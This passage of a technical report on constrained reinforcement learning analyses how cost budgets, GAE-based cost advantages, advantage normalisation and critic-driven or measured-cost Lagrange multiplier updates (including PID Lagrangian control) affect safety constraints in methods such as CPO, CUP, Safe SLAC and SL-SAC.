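The other approach is to let the agent keep count. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, adds to the state a number z that starts at 1 and falls with each cost:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}$$

With a budget of 25, each unit of cost reduces z, the fraction of the budget remaining, by 0.04. Tetteh and Fleming tested a version of this method that replaces the task reward with a penalty on every step where z is below zero. The method counts costs without discounting, as the benchmark's budget does, and needs neither a cost critic nor a multiplier.

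It solves a stricter problem, however. The penalty applies in each episode that exceeds the budget, so a policy that meets the budget only on average is no longer acceptable. The reward critic also reintroduces discounting. At a gamma of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its size, so the agent has little reason to save its budget early in the episode. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of budget and penalty on one navigation task. None brought the worst tenth of episodes within the budget, and heavier penalties drove the reward towards zero. They ran each setting with one random seed, so the result is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of any flaw in the formulation.

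The agent also needs to know how much time it has left. With 5 units of its cost budget remaining, it can take some risk if 10 steps remain, but not if 900 do. Sun and colleagues therefore add both the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state. Their method ends an episode as soon as the policy exceeds its budget. They prove that, in deterministic environments, the best policy is the same as in the original problem if the final reward for ending this way is low enough. In their experiments they simplify the method by treating any cost as a violation, which loses reward on tasks that allow some cost. Ending episodes early also confines the agent to a small part of the environment, so they had to add a learned context variable to help the policy generalise.

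A designer can also track a discounted budget exactly. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, work with offline data and give the simplest update as

$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-c}{\gamma}$$

where δ is the remaining budget. The division by gamma converts it to the units of the next step. With a budget of 2.5 and no cost, δ grows by 1% per step and reaches 25 after about 230 steps. This is why a late run of costs can satisfy a discounted constraint so easily. The agent may take only those actions from which some policy can keep the expected future cost within δ, so lambda is unnecessary.

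Brahmanage and Kumar point out that exact tracking enforces the constraint in a deterministic environment but not in a random one. Suppose δ is 2.5 and an action leads to a total cost of 0 or 4 with equal chance. The rule allows the action because its expected cost is 2, but if the cost turns out to be 4, the agent has exceeded δ and no action satisfies the rule. They therefore track a different quantity in random environments. Their constraint is discounted in both cases, so an episode budget of 25 still needs converting.

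Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, argue that extra state variables increase both the size of the data set and the dimension of the state, which makes training more demanding and may limit how far the approach scales. They instead generate whole trajectories with a diffusion model and keep only those whose total cost fits the budget. Their definition of total cost includes a discount factor that may equal 1, and their budget means the same as the benchmark's only when it does.

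## How does generalised advantage estimation distort the cost signal?

On-policy methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually train a cost critic that takes only the state. The actor can't differentiate such a critic with respect to the action, so it learns from the cost advantage instead:

$$A_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)-V_c(s)$$

V_c(s) is the discounted cost return from state s when the policy picks the action. The advantage averages zero over the policy's actions in every state.

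### The estimator

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) builds this number from the critic's TD errors. A TD error is the amount by which one step's cost plus the discounted next prediction exceeds the previous prediction:

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\hat{V}_c(s_{t+1})-\hat{V}_c(s_t)$$

GAE adds up the TD errors from step t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma g)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

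The decay g lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it lambda, but this report uses lambda only for the multiplier. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed the formula for rewards in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), and the cost version has the same form. At g = 0 the estimate is a single TD error, which relies heavily on the critic. At g = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the measured discounted cost return minus the critic's prediction for the starting state.

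Between these extremes, a cost k steps ahead enters in two ways. A share g^k of it comes from measurement, and the critic has to supply the rest:

| Steps until the cost | Measured share, g = 0.95 | Measured share, g = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 74% |
| 17 | 42% | 60% |
| 25 | 28% | 47% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

The usual measure of the horizon is 1/(1 − γg). With γ = 0.99, that is about 17 steps for g = 0.95 and 25 for g = 0.97. Costs beyond the horizon reach the actor mainly through the critic, so in a 1,000-step episode the actor relies on it for almost all costs more than a few dozen steps away.

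The steeper discount applies only to measured costs, so an accurate critic fully compensates for it. Schulman and colleagues explain that a g below 1 biases the policy gradient only when the critic is wrong, whereas a gamma below 1 biases it however accurate the critic is.

### What a critic error does to the estimate

Let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, negative if it underestimates. Substituting the true value plus e(s) into the formula shifts the advantage estimate by

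$$-e(s_t)+\gamma(1-g)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma g)^{l}\,e(s_{t+l+1})$$

The first term is the same for every action in s_t. Action probabilities sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every action's estimate doesn't change the average gradient, although it adds noise in a finite batch. The second term contains the critic's errors at the states the robot reaches afterwards. Different actions lead to different states, so this term can change which action appears to have the lower cost.

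In the off-policy case, a critic error that varies only with the state does no harm. An on-policy critic takes only the state as input, so all its errors are of this kind, but they still affect the actor through the critic's estimates for later states.

If e is the same everywhere, the weights in the second term add up to γ(1 − g)/(1 − γg), which is 0.83 at g = 0.95. A constant underestimate of 1 thus raises every advantage by 0.17 and leaves the average gradient unchanged. This does not hold when a fall ends the episode early, because the algorithm then uses a prediction of zero, which has no error. With the same underestimate, the cost advantage of an action that leads straight to a fall is 0.83 too high relative to other actions. With an overestimate of 1 it is 0.83 too low, which pushes the robot towards falling.

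An error concentrated near hazards does more damage. Suppose the critic is accurate except in the ten states on the approach to a hazard, where its predictions are 2 too low. At a junction, the robot can turn towards the hazard and spend its next ten steps in those states, or turn away. At g = 0.95, the estimate for turning towards the hazard is 0.76 too low. If that turn actually leads to 0.6 more cost than turning away, it appears to lead to 0.16 less. The actor then becomes more likely to turn towards the hazard, and a higher lambda strengthens this effect. At g = 0.97 the error is 0.50 and the ranking is still correct, while at g = 0 the error is almost 2.

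Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating cost is harmful mainly in high-cost regions, where it encourages exploration of unsafe states. The GAE formula supports this for the actor's update. But for CPO and PID Lagrangian, they plot the critic's error over training time, not across the state space. The same curve could come from a uniform underestimate, which would not mislead a GAE-based actor, or from one concentrated at the hazards, which would.

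### The trade with noise when costs are rare

Raising g towards 1 reduces the bias but adds noise, because each estimate includes the random costs of roughly the next hundred steps. If a policy incurs costs independently on 2.5% of steps and the critic predicts the same value in every state, the standard deviation of the advantage estimate is 1.11 at g = 1 and 0.46 at g = 0.95.

The lower g helps when the cost soon follows the action and hurts when it comes much later. For an action that causes a cost 5 steps later, g = 0.95 keeps 77% of the signal and 41% of the noise, so the actor needs less than a third as much data to detect the effect. For an action that causes a cost 50 steps later, only 8% of the signal remains, and the actor needs 29 times as much data. The lower g makes no difference to the data needed at a delay of about 17 steps, which is close to the horizon.

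Rarity reduces the noise by the same proportion at every g, so it doesn't change the break-even point. It does make the critic less accurate, and the calculation above assumes a critic that has learned nothing about where the costs are. An accurate critic's predicted cost would rise as soon as the robot turned towards the hazard, so the first TD error would contain the whole effect and a low g would lose none of it. With few examples to learn from, the critic's prediction may rise only at the hazard's edge, and GAE then gives that late TD error less weight in the advantage of the turn that caused it.

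A batch of 20,000 steps at an episode cost of 1 contains only about 20 costs, few enough for a network to memorise. Schulman and colleagues compute advantages before updating the critic because, if the critic had already fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy gradient would vanish. Updating the critic first could therefore erase the few cost signals in the batch.

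A designer can also move the cost signal earlier. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, adds to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This smooths out sparse costs, and in the paper's experiments it generally improved adherence to the original constraint.

Schulman and colleagues varied g for reward and got the best results at intermediate values, 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot. These ranges may not carry over to cost, which is rarer and gives the critic less to learn from. None of the experiments in this section varies g for cost alone while holding it fixed for reward. Such a test would be easy to run because the two advantages come from separate critics. By the arithmetic above, a higher g for cost should help most where early actions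 commit a robot to a distant hazard.

### When GAE touches only the actor

In the common form of PPO-Lagrangian, GAE affects the policy update but not lambda. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, into costs. Its actor learns from the mixture

$$\hat{A}_{\text{mix}}=\hat{A}_r-\sum_{k}\lambda_k\hat{A}_c^{(k)}$$

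with one multiplier for each rule, and each multiplier moves with the gap between the estimated cost return and its limit. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same structure to limit the power an underwater vehicle draws, and updates lambda with the average power over the latest batch.

When lambda is updated from measured costs, errors in the cost advantage have the same effect as the errors in the actor's critic described earlier. Lambda can compensate for an error that scales all the advantages by the same factor, but not for one that distorts some advantages more than others.

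The underwater method also subtracts the budget from each step's power use before computing the cost advantage, so that the advantage is positive when the policy is over budget. An accurate critic trained on the same shifted costs would cancel the subtraction, because advantages average zero over the policy's own actions whatever the budget is. The advantage's sign can therefore indicate whether the policy is over budget only while the critic is inaccurate.

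### When the advantage enters the constraint

CPO puts the cost advantage into the constraint itself. Before changing the current policy π_k to a new policy π, it requires

$$J_C+\frac{\bar A_c}{1-\gamma}\le d$$

The first term is the current policy's discounted cost, estimated from its own episodes. The second predicts how much the cost will change. In it, Ā_c is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. At a gamma of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies this average by 100, so an average error of 0.01 in the advantages of the new policy's actions changes the predicted cost by 1, compared with a converted budget of 2.5 in the running example.

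The practical algorithm uses the measured excess over the budget and the slope of the second term, so a constant critic error drops out. An error in scale does not. If the estimated slope is κ times the true one and the trust region (the limit on how far each update can move the policy) leaves enough room, an update that tries to land exactly on budget changes the excess from x to

$$x\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)$$

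With κ = 0.8, a policy that starts 1 over the budget is 0.25 under it after one update and 0.06 over it after the next. With κ = 0.5, the policy alternates between 1 over and 1 under. With κ below 0.5, the swings grow until the trust region limits them. CPO does not carry a Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next, so no multiplier can gradually compensate for κ. But CPO measures the cost afresh at each update, which keeps the policy from drifting steadily away from the budget.

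The theorem behind CPO holds for any function in place of the critic. A poor critic makes the bound looser, not false. The bound is already loose with exact advantages, since after one update the cost can be as high as

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, gamma at 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. The discounted cost return can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so in this case the guarantee rules nothing out. The better evidence is experimental: in the two simplest of the paper's tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit.

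Later methods kept this estimate of the constraint, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on it. Some put GAE in place of the exact advantage without a theory to justify it, according to Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, who set out to supply one. Their algorithm, CUP, first improves the reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one that satisfies the estimated constraint. Their bounds replace gamma in the factor 1/(1 − γ) with

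$$\tilde{\gamma}=\frac{\gamma(1-g)}{1-\gamma g}$$

which *CSPO* calls an effective discount factor. It equals the total weight that GAE gives to later critic errors, 0.83 at g = 0.95. At g = 0 it equals gamma, and the bound becomes CPO's.

The practical version of CUP estimates the cost of a candidate policy as

$$\hat{J}_C+\frac{1}{1-\tilde{\gamma}}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t|s_t)}\,\hat{A}^{C}_t$$

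plus a penalty for the distance between the two policies. A constant critic error e shifts every advantage by −e(1 − γ̃), so before the policy has moved it shifts the whole estimate by −e. A critic that underestimates by 1 therefore makes the estimated cost 1 too high. This is the reverse of what happens when a critic's prediction serves directly as the dual signal, because GAE subtracts the critic's prediction for the current state.

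The paper gives two forms of the multiplier update. The derivation compares this whole estimate with the budget, so a constant underestimate would make the policy too cautious. The experimental section compares only the estimated cost return with the budget and leaves out the advantages. Anyone implementing CUP should know which form their code uses. Subtracting the batch average from the cost advantages removes the offset in either case.

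The estimate also understates how much a new policy will change the cost. In the theorem, the ratio of new to old action probabilities applies to every TD error in the sum. The practical formula applies it only to the first action, so the later TD errors average zero if the critic is accurate. For an average advantage of 0.01 and g = 0.95, the estimate then predicts a cost increase of 0.06, while CPO's formula predicts 1. The multiplier can compensate for the difference after the next batch of costs is measured, but the estimate is a poor check on a single update.

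Yang and colleagues report that CUP stayed under the cost limit on all five simulated running tasks in their main table. On the swimming robot, with a limit of 24.5, the average cost over ten seeds was 23.3 for CUP and 54.9 for PPO-Lagrangian. The two algorithms differ in much more than their use of GAE, and the sensitivity tests in the main text vary the multiplier, the step size and the cost limit, but not g. The results therefore support CUP as a whole but provide little evidence about the GAE-based bounds.

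### Normalised advantages and the effective multiplier

PPO implementations often standardise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In ordinary reinforcement learning this changes only the size of the policy step, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets it that way. In its experiments, standardising helped on some tasks and hurt on others. During training, the standard deviation fell quickly on some tasks and rose gradually on others.

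With two advantages, the division can change the exchange rate between reward and cost. If the program standardises each one separately and then combines them, the weight that actually applies to cost is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_c}$$

where σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. The rarer the costs, the smaller σ_c and the larger the effective multiplier. The table uses g = 0.95, a reward standard deviation of 1, independent costs and a critic that predicts the same value everywhere.

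| Episode cost | Standard deviation of cost advantage | Effective multiplier when lambda is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 10.8 |

An action that gains 0.5 in reward advantage and adds 0.4 in cost advantage has a net gain of 0.1 when the Lagrange multiplier is 1, so it is worth taking. After the reward and cost advantages are standardised separately at an episode cost of 25, the same action has a net loss of 0.37, so the actor avoids it.

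This feedback works against the dual update. When a policy becomes safer, the penalty per unit of cost rises just as lambda should be lowering it. When the episode cost climbs from 25 to 100, the penalty per unit halves. A measured dual signal still eventually brings the cost back to the budget, but lambda has to move further.

Small batches add random variation to the effective multiplier. At an episode cost of 1, a batch of 4,000 steps contains four costs on average, and often between two and six. The standard deviation σ_c grows roughly with the square root of the number of costs, so the effective multiplier can differ by a factor of 1.7 between batches from the same policy. About 2% of batches contain no costs. In those batches, σ_c reflects only the critic's fluctuations, and dividing by it enlarges them to the size of a real signal.

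The alternative is to combine the advantages first, then divide by a single standard deviation. This scales reward and cost by the same factor, so the exchange rate stays at lambda. However, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this order worked worse. They studied GRPO, a method for fine-tuning language models that has no critic and therefore no GAE. It samples several answers to the same prompt and standardises their scores within that group.

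They attribute the problem to the shared denominator, which they say changes the relative weight of reward and cost. But their formula divides both terms by the same number within a group, so the ratio there doesn't change. The problem appears when comparing groups. If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward and one breaks a rule, the combined scores differ only by the penalty. Standardising then gives the attempt that broke the rule a score of −2.65 whether lambda is 0.01 or 0.5, because lambda cancels out. Lambda therefore loses its effect in groups where only the cost varies.

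This fits their experiment on a small grid with lava tiles and a battery that runs down. With scores combined first, violations fell to almost zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small and the constraints allowed a rate of 1%. With separate standardisation, violation rates rose towards the limit, which let the agent use its violation budget. On a driving benchmark, the car stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of ordinary scenes with separate standardisation and 88.7% with combined scores, against a target of 99%. On school mathematics problems, the largest model answered 88.7% correctly with separate standardisation and 73.1% with combined scores.

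These results may not transfer to PPO-Lagrangian, which standardises over thousands of steps from many states. Reward advantages almost always vary in such a batch, so lambda does not cancel. PPO can also standardise the reward advantage but only subtract the mean from the cost advantage. The effective multiplier is then λσ_r, which still drifts with the reward but no longer jumps when costs become rare.

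## Should the multiplier follow the critic or the measured episode costs?

When the dual update compares measured episode costs with the budget, the critic's errors affect the policy only through the actor update. Many off-policy algorithms nevertheless use the critic's predictions in the dual update, with good reason.

### What the critic offers

An off-policy run of a million steps, split into 1,000-step episodes, yields 1,000 measured episode costs. The same run often includes about a million gradient updates, and the critic's cost estimate can change after each one.

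The critic also estimates the cost of the current policy, even when it learns from older policies' steps. A measured episode cost is more out of date. If the algorithm updates the policy at every step, the total for a 1,000-step episode mixes the costs of 1,000 slightly different policies.

Fresh episodes are not always available. Wu and colleagues tested their method on automated bidding in a semi-batch regime, where the policy that collects the data stays fixed throughout each long collection period. Suppose the last collected episodes had an average cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the algorithm makes 10,000 updates with a step size of 0.001 before it collects again. A critic can at least update its cost estimate as the policy changes, but a dual signal based on measured costs would stay at 30 and raise lambda by 50, however safe the policy became.

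The critic's average is also much less noisy. If its predictions vary between states with a standard deviation of 2 around a mean of 2.5, the average over a batch of 256 has a standard error of 0.125, or 5%. Averages of ten episode costs can have a standard error of more than 50%, as the next calculations show. But the standard error measures only the variation between batches. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the critic makes in most states, because that error is the same in every batch.

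### What measured costs offer

Measured episode costs are in the same units as the budget, so the designer does not have to convert from a discounted scale. They are also free of critic bias, so the true cost settles at the budget.

Updating lambda from measured costs also keeps the critic's errors out of the multiplier. If the critic underestimates the cost of a risky shortcut, the actor starts to use it. If the critic also drives the dual update, lambda then falls or stays the same when it should rise, whereas measured costs would raise it. Keswani and colleagues make this argument against WCSAC, a version of soft actor-critic that Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that constrains the worst part of the cost distribution. WCSAC's multiplier follows the critic's estimate of that risk, so the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the risk early in training.

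### Safe SLAC

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, which introduced Safe SLAC, gives the most direct report of a critic-driven multiplier failing. Its agents see a simulated arena only through 64-by-64-pixel images from a first-person camera. A learned model compresses the sequence of images into an estimate of the hidden state and predicts the next image, the reward and whether a cost will occur. The actor and the critics work from that estimate.

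Critic bias, which the researchers attributed to the limited camera view, off-policy data and one-step targets, kept these agents from learning safe policies even with the techniques from the TD3 paper. The researchers then updated the multiplier using the undiscounted cost of each training episode instead of the critic's estimate, while the actor still learned from the cost critic. The agents became safe on nearly all tasks after this one change, so the critic probably ranked actions well enough and was mainly wrong about the level of cost.

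That reading overlooks a possible mismatch between discounted predictions and an undiscounted budget, though. Safe SLAC repeats each action twice, so a 1,000-step episode contains 500 decisions, and its cost critic uses a discount factor of 0.995. For a policy exactly on the budget of 25, with evenly spread costs, a perfect critic would predict 9.2 at the start of an episode. If the failed version compared such predictions with 25, the episode cost would have settled near 68 even without learning error. The paper does not specify whether that version converted the budget to a discounted one. It also reports no measurement of the critic's bias and no learning curves for the critic-driven agents, so readers can't tell how much of the failure came from learning error and how much from the mismatch.

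The published experiments cover six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and three random seeds each. The researchers evaluated each policy on ten episodes at a time and did not use those episodes to adjust lambda. On two of the goal tasks, Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA, an earlier image-based method that plans for the worst case. On a box-pushing task, the policy was safe but its reward hardly improved, which the researchers attribute to the box blocking the camera's view.

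The exception was DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. Safe SLAC earned far more reward than the other methods there, but its mean cost was slightly over the limit. Raising the multiplier's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made the policy significantly safer and lowered the reward. An accurate cost signal doesn't help if lambda moves too slowly. For lambda to rise by 1, the excess costs in successive updates must add up to 500,000 at the lower rate and about 167,000 at the higher one. The violation therefore seems to have occurred because lambda had not yet risen far enough, not because of bias. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check the released code, because the paper's hyperparameter table lists a learning rate of 0.0002, a hundred times the default given in the text.

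### How noisy are measured costs?

Take a policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of four and zero in the others. Its mean cost is 25, exactly on budget, and the standard deviation of a single episode's cost is

$$100\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 43.3$$

so an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 14. Such an average can only be 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on. It is 20 or less in 53% of cases, so lambda falls, and it is 40 or more in 22%, so lambda rises sharply, although the policy is the same each time.

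The amount of noise depends on how the costs bunch together. All three policies in the table have a mean cost of 25.

| Policy | Standard deviation of one episode | Standard error over 10 episodes | Episodes needed for a standard error of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cost on 2.5% of steps | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Cost of 100 in one episode of 4 | 43.3 | 13.7 | 300 |
| Cost of 250 in one episode of 10 | 75 | 23.7 | 900 |

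The last row needs 900,000 steps, nearly all of a million-step run, but the case is plausible. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies on PointPush1, the box-pushing task, whose mean cost was 20 while the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. That tenth accounted for nearly all of the mean.

As a rough comparison, if the critic's signal is 5 too low on the scale of the budget, a measured average is closer to the truth on typical updates once its standard error drops below 5. That takes one episode for the policy in the first row, 75 for the second and 225 for the third. A moderately biased critic can therefore be the better signal for a short stretch of training with bunched costs. Over a long run, the comparison shifts toward the measured average, because lambda adds up the errors, and the critic's constant error accumulates while random errors largely cancel.

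Random errors still make the true cost wander. Let s be the amount by which the policy's cost falls when lambda rises by 1, and suppose the policy adapts fully between dual updates. If the signal has a standard error σ, the true cost then varies around the budget with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta s}{2-\eta s}}$$

The product ηs is the share of a real excess that one update removes. A larger share corrects the excess faster but makes the true cost noisier. With a σ of 13.7, the true cost varies by about 3 when the share is 0.1 and by about 8 when it is 0.5.

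### Noise and the floor at zero

So far the noise has changed only the spread of the cost, not its average. The multiplier's floor at zero lowers the long-run average below the budget, because each time the floor stops a decrease, the algorithm leaves some unused budget uncounted.

The lopsided critic signal that raised lambda to an average of 1.5 in an earlier example could just as well be a measured one, from a policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of five. For small steps, the average of lambda in such a case is roughly

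$$\bar\lambda\approx\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2m}$$

where m is the margin by which the policy is under budget. With η = 0.01, a variance of 1,600 and a margin of 5, this gives 1.6. Averaging ten episodes before each update divides the variance by ten. But lambda then moves only once per ten episodes, and if the designer multiplies η by ten to keep the response equally quick, the two changes cancel. Only a slower lambda, or less noisy episodes, removes this kind of excess conservatism.

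### How delay turns into oscillation

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* describes the ordinary dual update in the language of control engineering. Lambda adds up past excesses, so it behaves as an integral controller, and integral control by itself tends to oscillate. A small model shows why. Let time run in episodes, and suppose the cost falls at a rate proportional to the amount by which lambda exceeds its ideal value λ*:

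$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=-a(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta(J-d)$$

Together these describe an oscillation that repeats every 2π/√(aη) episodes. For example, suppose a = 0.2, η = 0.005, the ideal lambda is 2, and the cost passes the budget of 25 while lambda is still zero. The cost climbs to 37.6 before lambda is large enough to bring it down. By the time the cost is back at 25, lambda has reached 4, twice its ideal value, so the cost keeps falling to 12.4. The cycle takes about 200 episodes. Lambda peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, a lag that Stooke and colleagues also saw in the training curves of a four-legged robot.

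The dual signal in this model is so far exact and immediate, so a perfect critic would produce the same swings. A sliding window makes them worse because it adds delay. The average over the last ten episodes describes the policy as it was about five episodes ago, and with that lag each swing in the model is 1.6 times as large as the one before. With a tenfold higher η, the first overshoot shrinks from 12.6 to 4, but each swing is then more than four times as large as the last. Real training has some damping, so the swings need not grow like this, but the model shows why a faster multiplier can remove oscillation when the signal is fresh and cause it when the signal is stale.

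The window is a particular problem for off-policy algorithms. With one gradient update per step and 1,000-step episodes, data from five episodes ago are 5,000 updates old. On-policy algorithms can update lambda from the batch they have just collected, with almost no delay.

Swings in cost around the budget reduce reward even if the average cost matches the budget. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed values of lambda on eight tasks and plotted reward against cost. On PointCircle1, reward drops steeply as the cost falls below about 20 but hardly increases as the cost rises above that. A policy whose cost swings between 12 and 38 on this task therefore loses much more reward in its low-cost phases than it gains in its high-cost phases. If lambda reaches its lower bound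 during the swings, the average cost also drops below the budget.

### Whose costs does the agent measure?

During training episodes, soft actor-critic explores by drawing each action at random around a mean, but researchers usually turn this randomness off for evaluation. A robot's mean action might keep it just under a speed limit, while random variation takes it over the limit on 2.5% of steps. Its training episodes would have a cost of 25, and lambda would stop changing. With the randomness off, the robot would never break the speed limit and would run more slowly than the constraint requires. Evaluation cost can also be higher than training cost, if a robot without random variation gets stuck in a hazard that a random push would have freed it from.

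Tetteh and Fleming trained a four-legged Ant robot once with a multiplier that reacted to cost during training. The logged return was 2,715 at 688,000 steps, but the final policy, run without randomness, had a return of −628. Its worst episodes had a cost of only 6.1. The two returns come from different points in training, so exploration may explain only part of the gap. With a multiplier fixed in advance, three seeds averaged a return of 2,656, and Tetteh and Fleming used fixed multipliers for the rest of their experiments. They caution that a single run doesn't show that fixed multipliers are better in general.

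The critic doesn't solve this problem in plain soft actor-critic, because it learns the cost of the same random policy. It does help if the agent collects data with a deliberately altered policy. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, for example, shifts each action towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost, but only during data collection. Measured costs would include the effect of these shifts, whereas a critic trained on the target policy's actions estimates the cost of the policy the designer will deploy.

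Separate evaluation episodes would remove the mismatch. However, running ten of them for every ten training episodes doubles the number of environment steps, and if the policy is unsafe, the evaluation episodes are unsafe too.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' answer to oscillation was to add two terms to the integral. Their PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative) computes lambda afresh at each update:

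$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary dual update.

The proportional term acts at once and disappears with the excess. At a K_P of 0.25, an excess of 20 adds 5 to lambda in one update, while an integral term with a K_I of 0.001 takes 250 updates to add as much. In the small model above, the proportional term damps the swings. A K_P of about 0.32 is enough to remove them entirely, and 0.25 removes most of them.

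They implemented this on top of PPO, using undiscounted episode costs as the signal. On DoggoButton1, a hard task for a four-legged robot, a K_P of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. On DoggoGoal2, they tested a wide range of K_I values, with four runs each. Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations smaller and faster, as the model predicts, but it lowered the reward. At a K_I of 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the agent could not make steady progress. With the proportional term, rewards stayed high over most of the K_I range and the total violation during training was lower. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

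Noise limits how strong these terms can be. With the bunched policy's standard error of 13.7, noise alone typically moves lambda by 3.4 per update when K_P is 0.25. The derivative term is also biased, because it counts rises in cost and ignores falls. If the true cost is constant and the noise is roughly normal, the average measured rise is still 0.56 times the standard error, or 7.7 here. While the integral term is positive, it can compensate for this offset, but once it reaches zero the offset remains as an unnecessary penalty. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms to cope with noisy estimates, but smoothing adds delay.

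Later comparisons were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) reported no significant difference between it and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, another on-policy method, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, their mean costs were 13.7 and 16.7, respectively, at the same reward.

Spoor and colleagues compared the plain dual update with PID control on eight tasks, each at two cost limits and with ten seeds. Neither was consistently better. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the plain update reached a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while PID control reached a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3. On PointCircle1 at the same limit, PID control had a lower cost than the plain update (4.1 against 9.6) and a similar return.

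Their settings may explain part of this. They used a K_P and a K_I of 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that K_P, an excess of 20 adds 0.002 to lambda, so the controller had almost no damping. It was also slow, since a constant excess of 20 over all 1,750 updates would raise lambda by 3.5. The experiment is a fair test of the configuration that, by their account, most people use, but it is little evidence about the strong proportional control of 2020.

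Whatever the gains, the integral term keeps changing until the cost signal equals the budget. PID control therefore settles at the same point as the plain update, and if the signal comes from a biased critic, the true cost misses the budget by the same amount under both.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm contains a close relative of the proportional term on the critic's side. They add a quadratic penalty to the objective, and the effect is to replace lambda in the actor's update with

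$$\tilde\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\lambda+c\left(\hat J_c-d\right)\right)$$

where c is now a constant and Ĵ_c is the critic's deliberately high estimate, averaged over states. This is a proportional gain of c on a critic-driven signal. It reacts within a single gradient step, and in their tests it made the oscillations much smaller than the high estimate alone did.

### Mixed designs

Several recent algorithms train the actor with a learned cost critic but update lambda from measured costs. In SL-SAC, by Keswani and colleagues, the critic predicts the whole distribution of the discounted cost return. The actor's penalty is the average of the worst part of that distribution, which is the worst half in the main experiments. Lambda follows the window of worst recent episode costs described earlier, but only after the first 100,000 steps, so that the costs of a nearly untrained policy don't affect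 it.

After that, SL-SAC updates lambda at every step, as a critic-based method could, but its window of episode costs changes only when an episode ends. Up to 1,000 consecutive updates therefore use the same measurement, so the step size has to be small enough that they don't move lambda too far.

The tail signal also changes the target. The policy that has a cost of 100 in one of every four episodes averages 50 over its worst half of episodes, so lambda rises even though the mean is on budget. Lambda stops rising when the worst half averages 25, which for this type of policy means an overall mean of 12.5. Keswani and colleagues prove that the tail signal is never below the mean, so it imposes a stricter constraint. Any accurate signal would produce part of the low cost in their results if it were held to an equally strict constraint.

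On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25 and five seeds, SL-SAC kept the mean cost within budget on every task and had the lowest cost on seven. The most useful comparison is with WCSAC, which uses the same risk level and number of quantiles but a critic-driven multiplier. On Walker2d, WCSAC had a mean cost of 29.1, while SL-SAC had a mean cost of 5.1 and a higher return. This fits the SL-SAC paper's argument about early underestimation of cost. But WCSAC stayed within budget on the other nine tasks, and on PointGoal1 it was too cautious, with a cost of 3.2 and a return of 5.5, against 16.9 and 11.0 for SL-SAC. The comparison can't show which signal is better for updating the multiplier, because the two algorithms also differ in their reward critics and how those critics are trained, and none of the ablations changes only the multiplier's signal.

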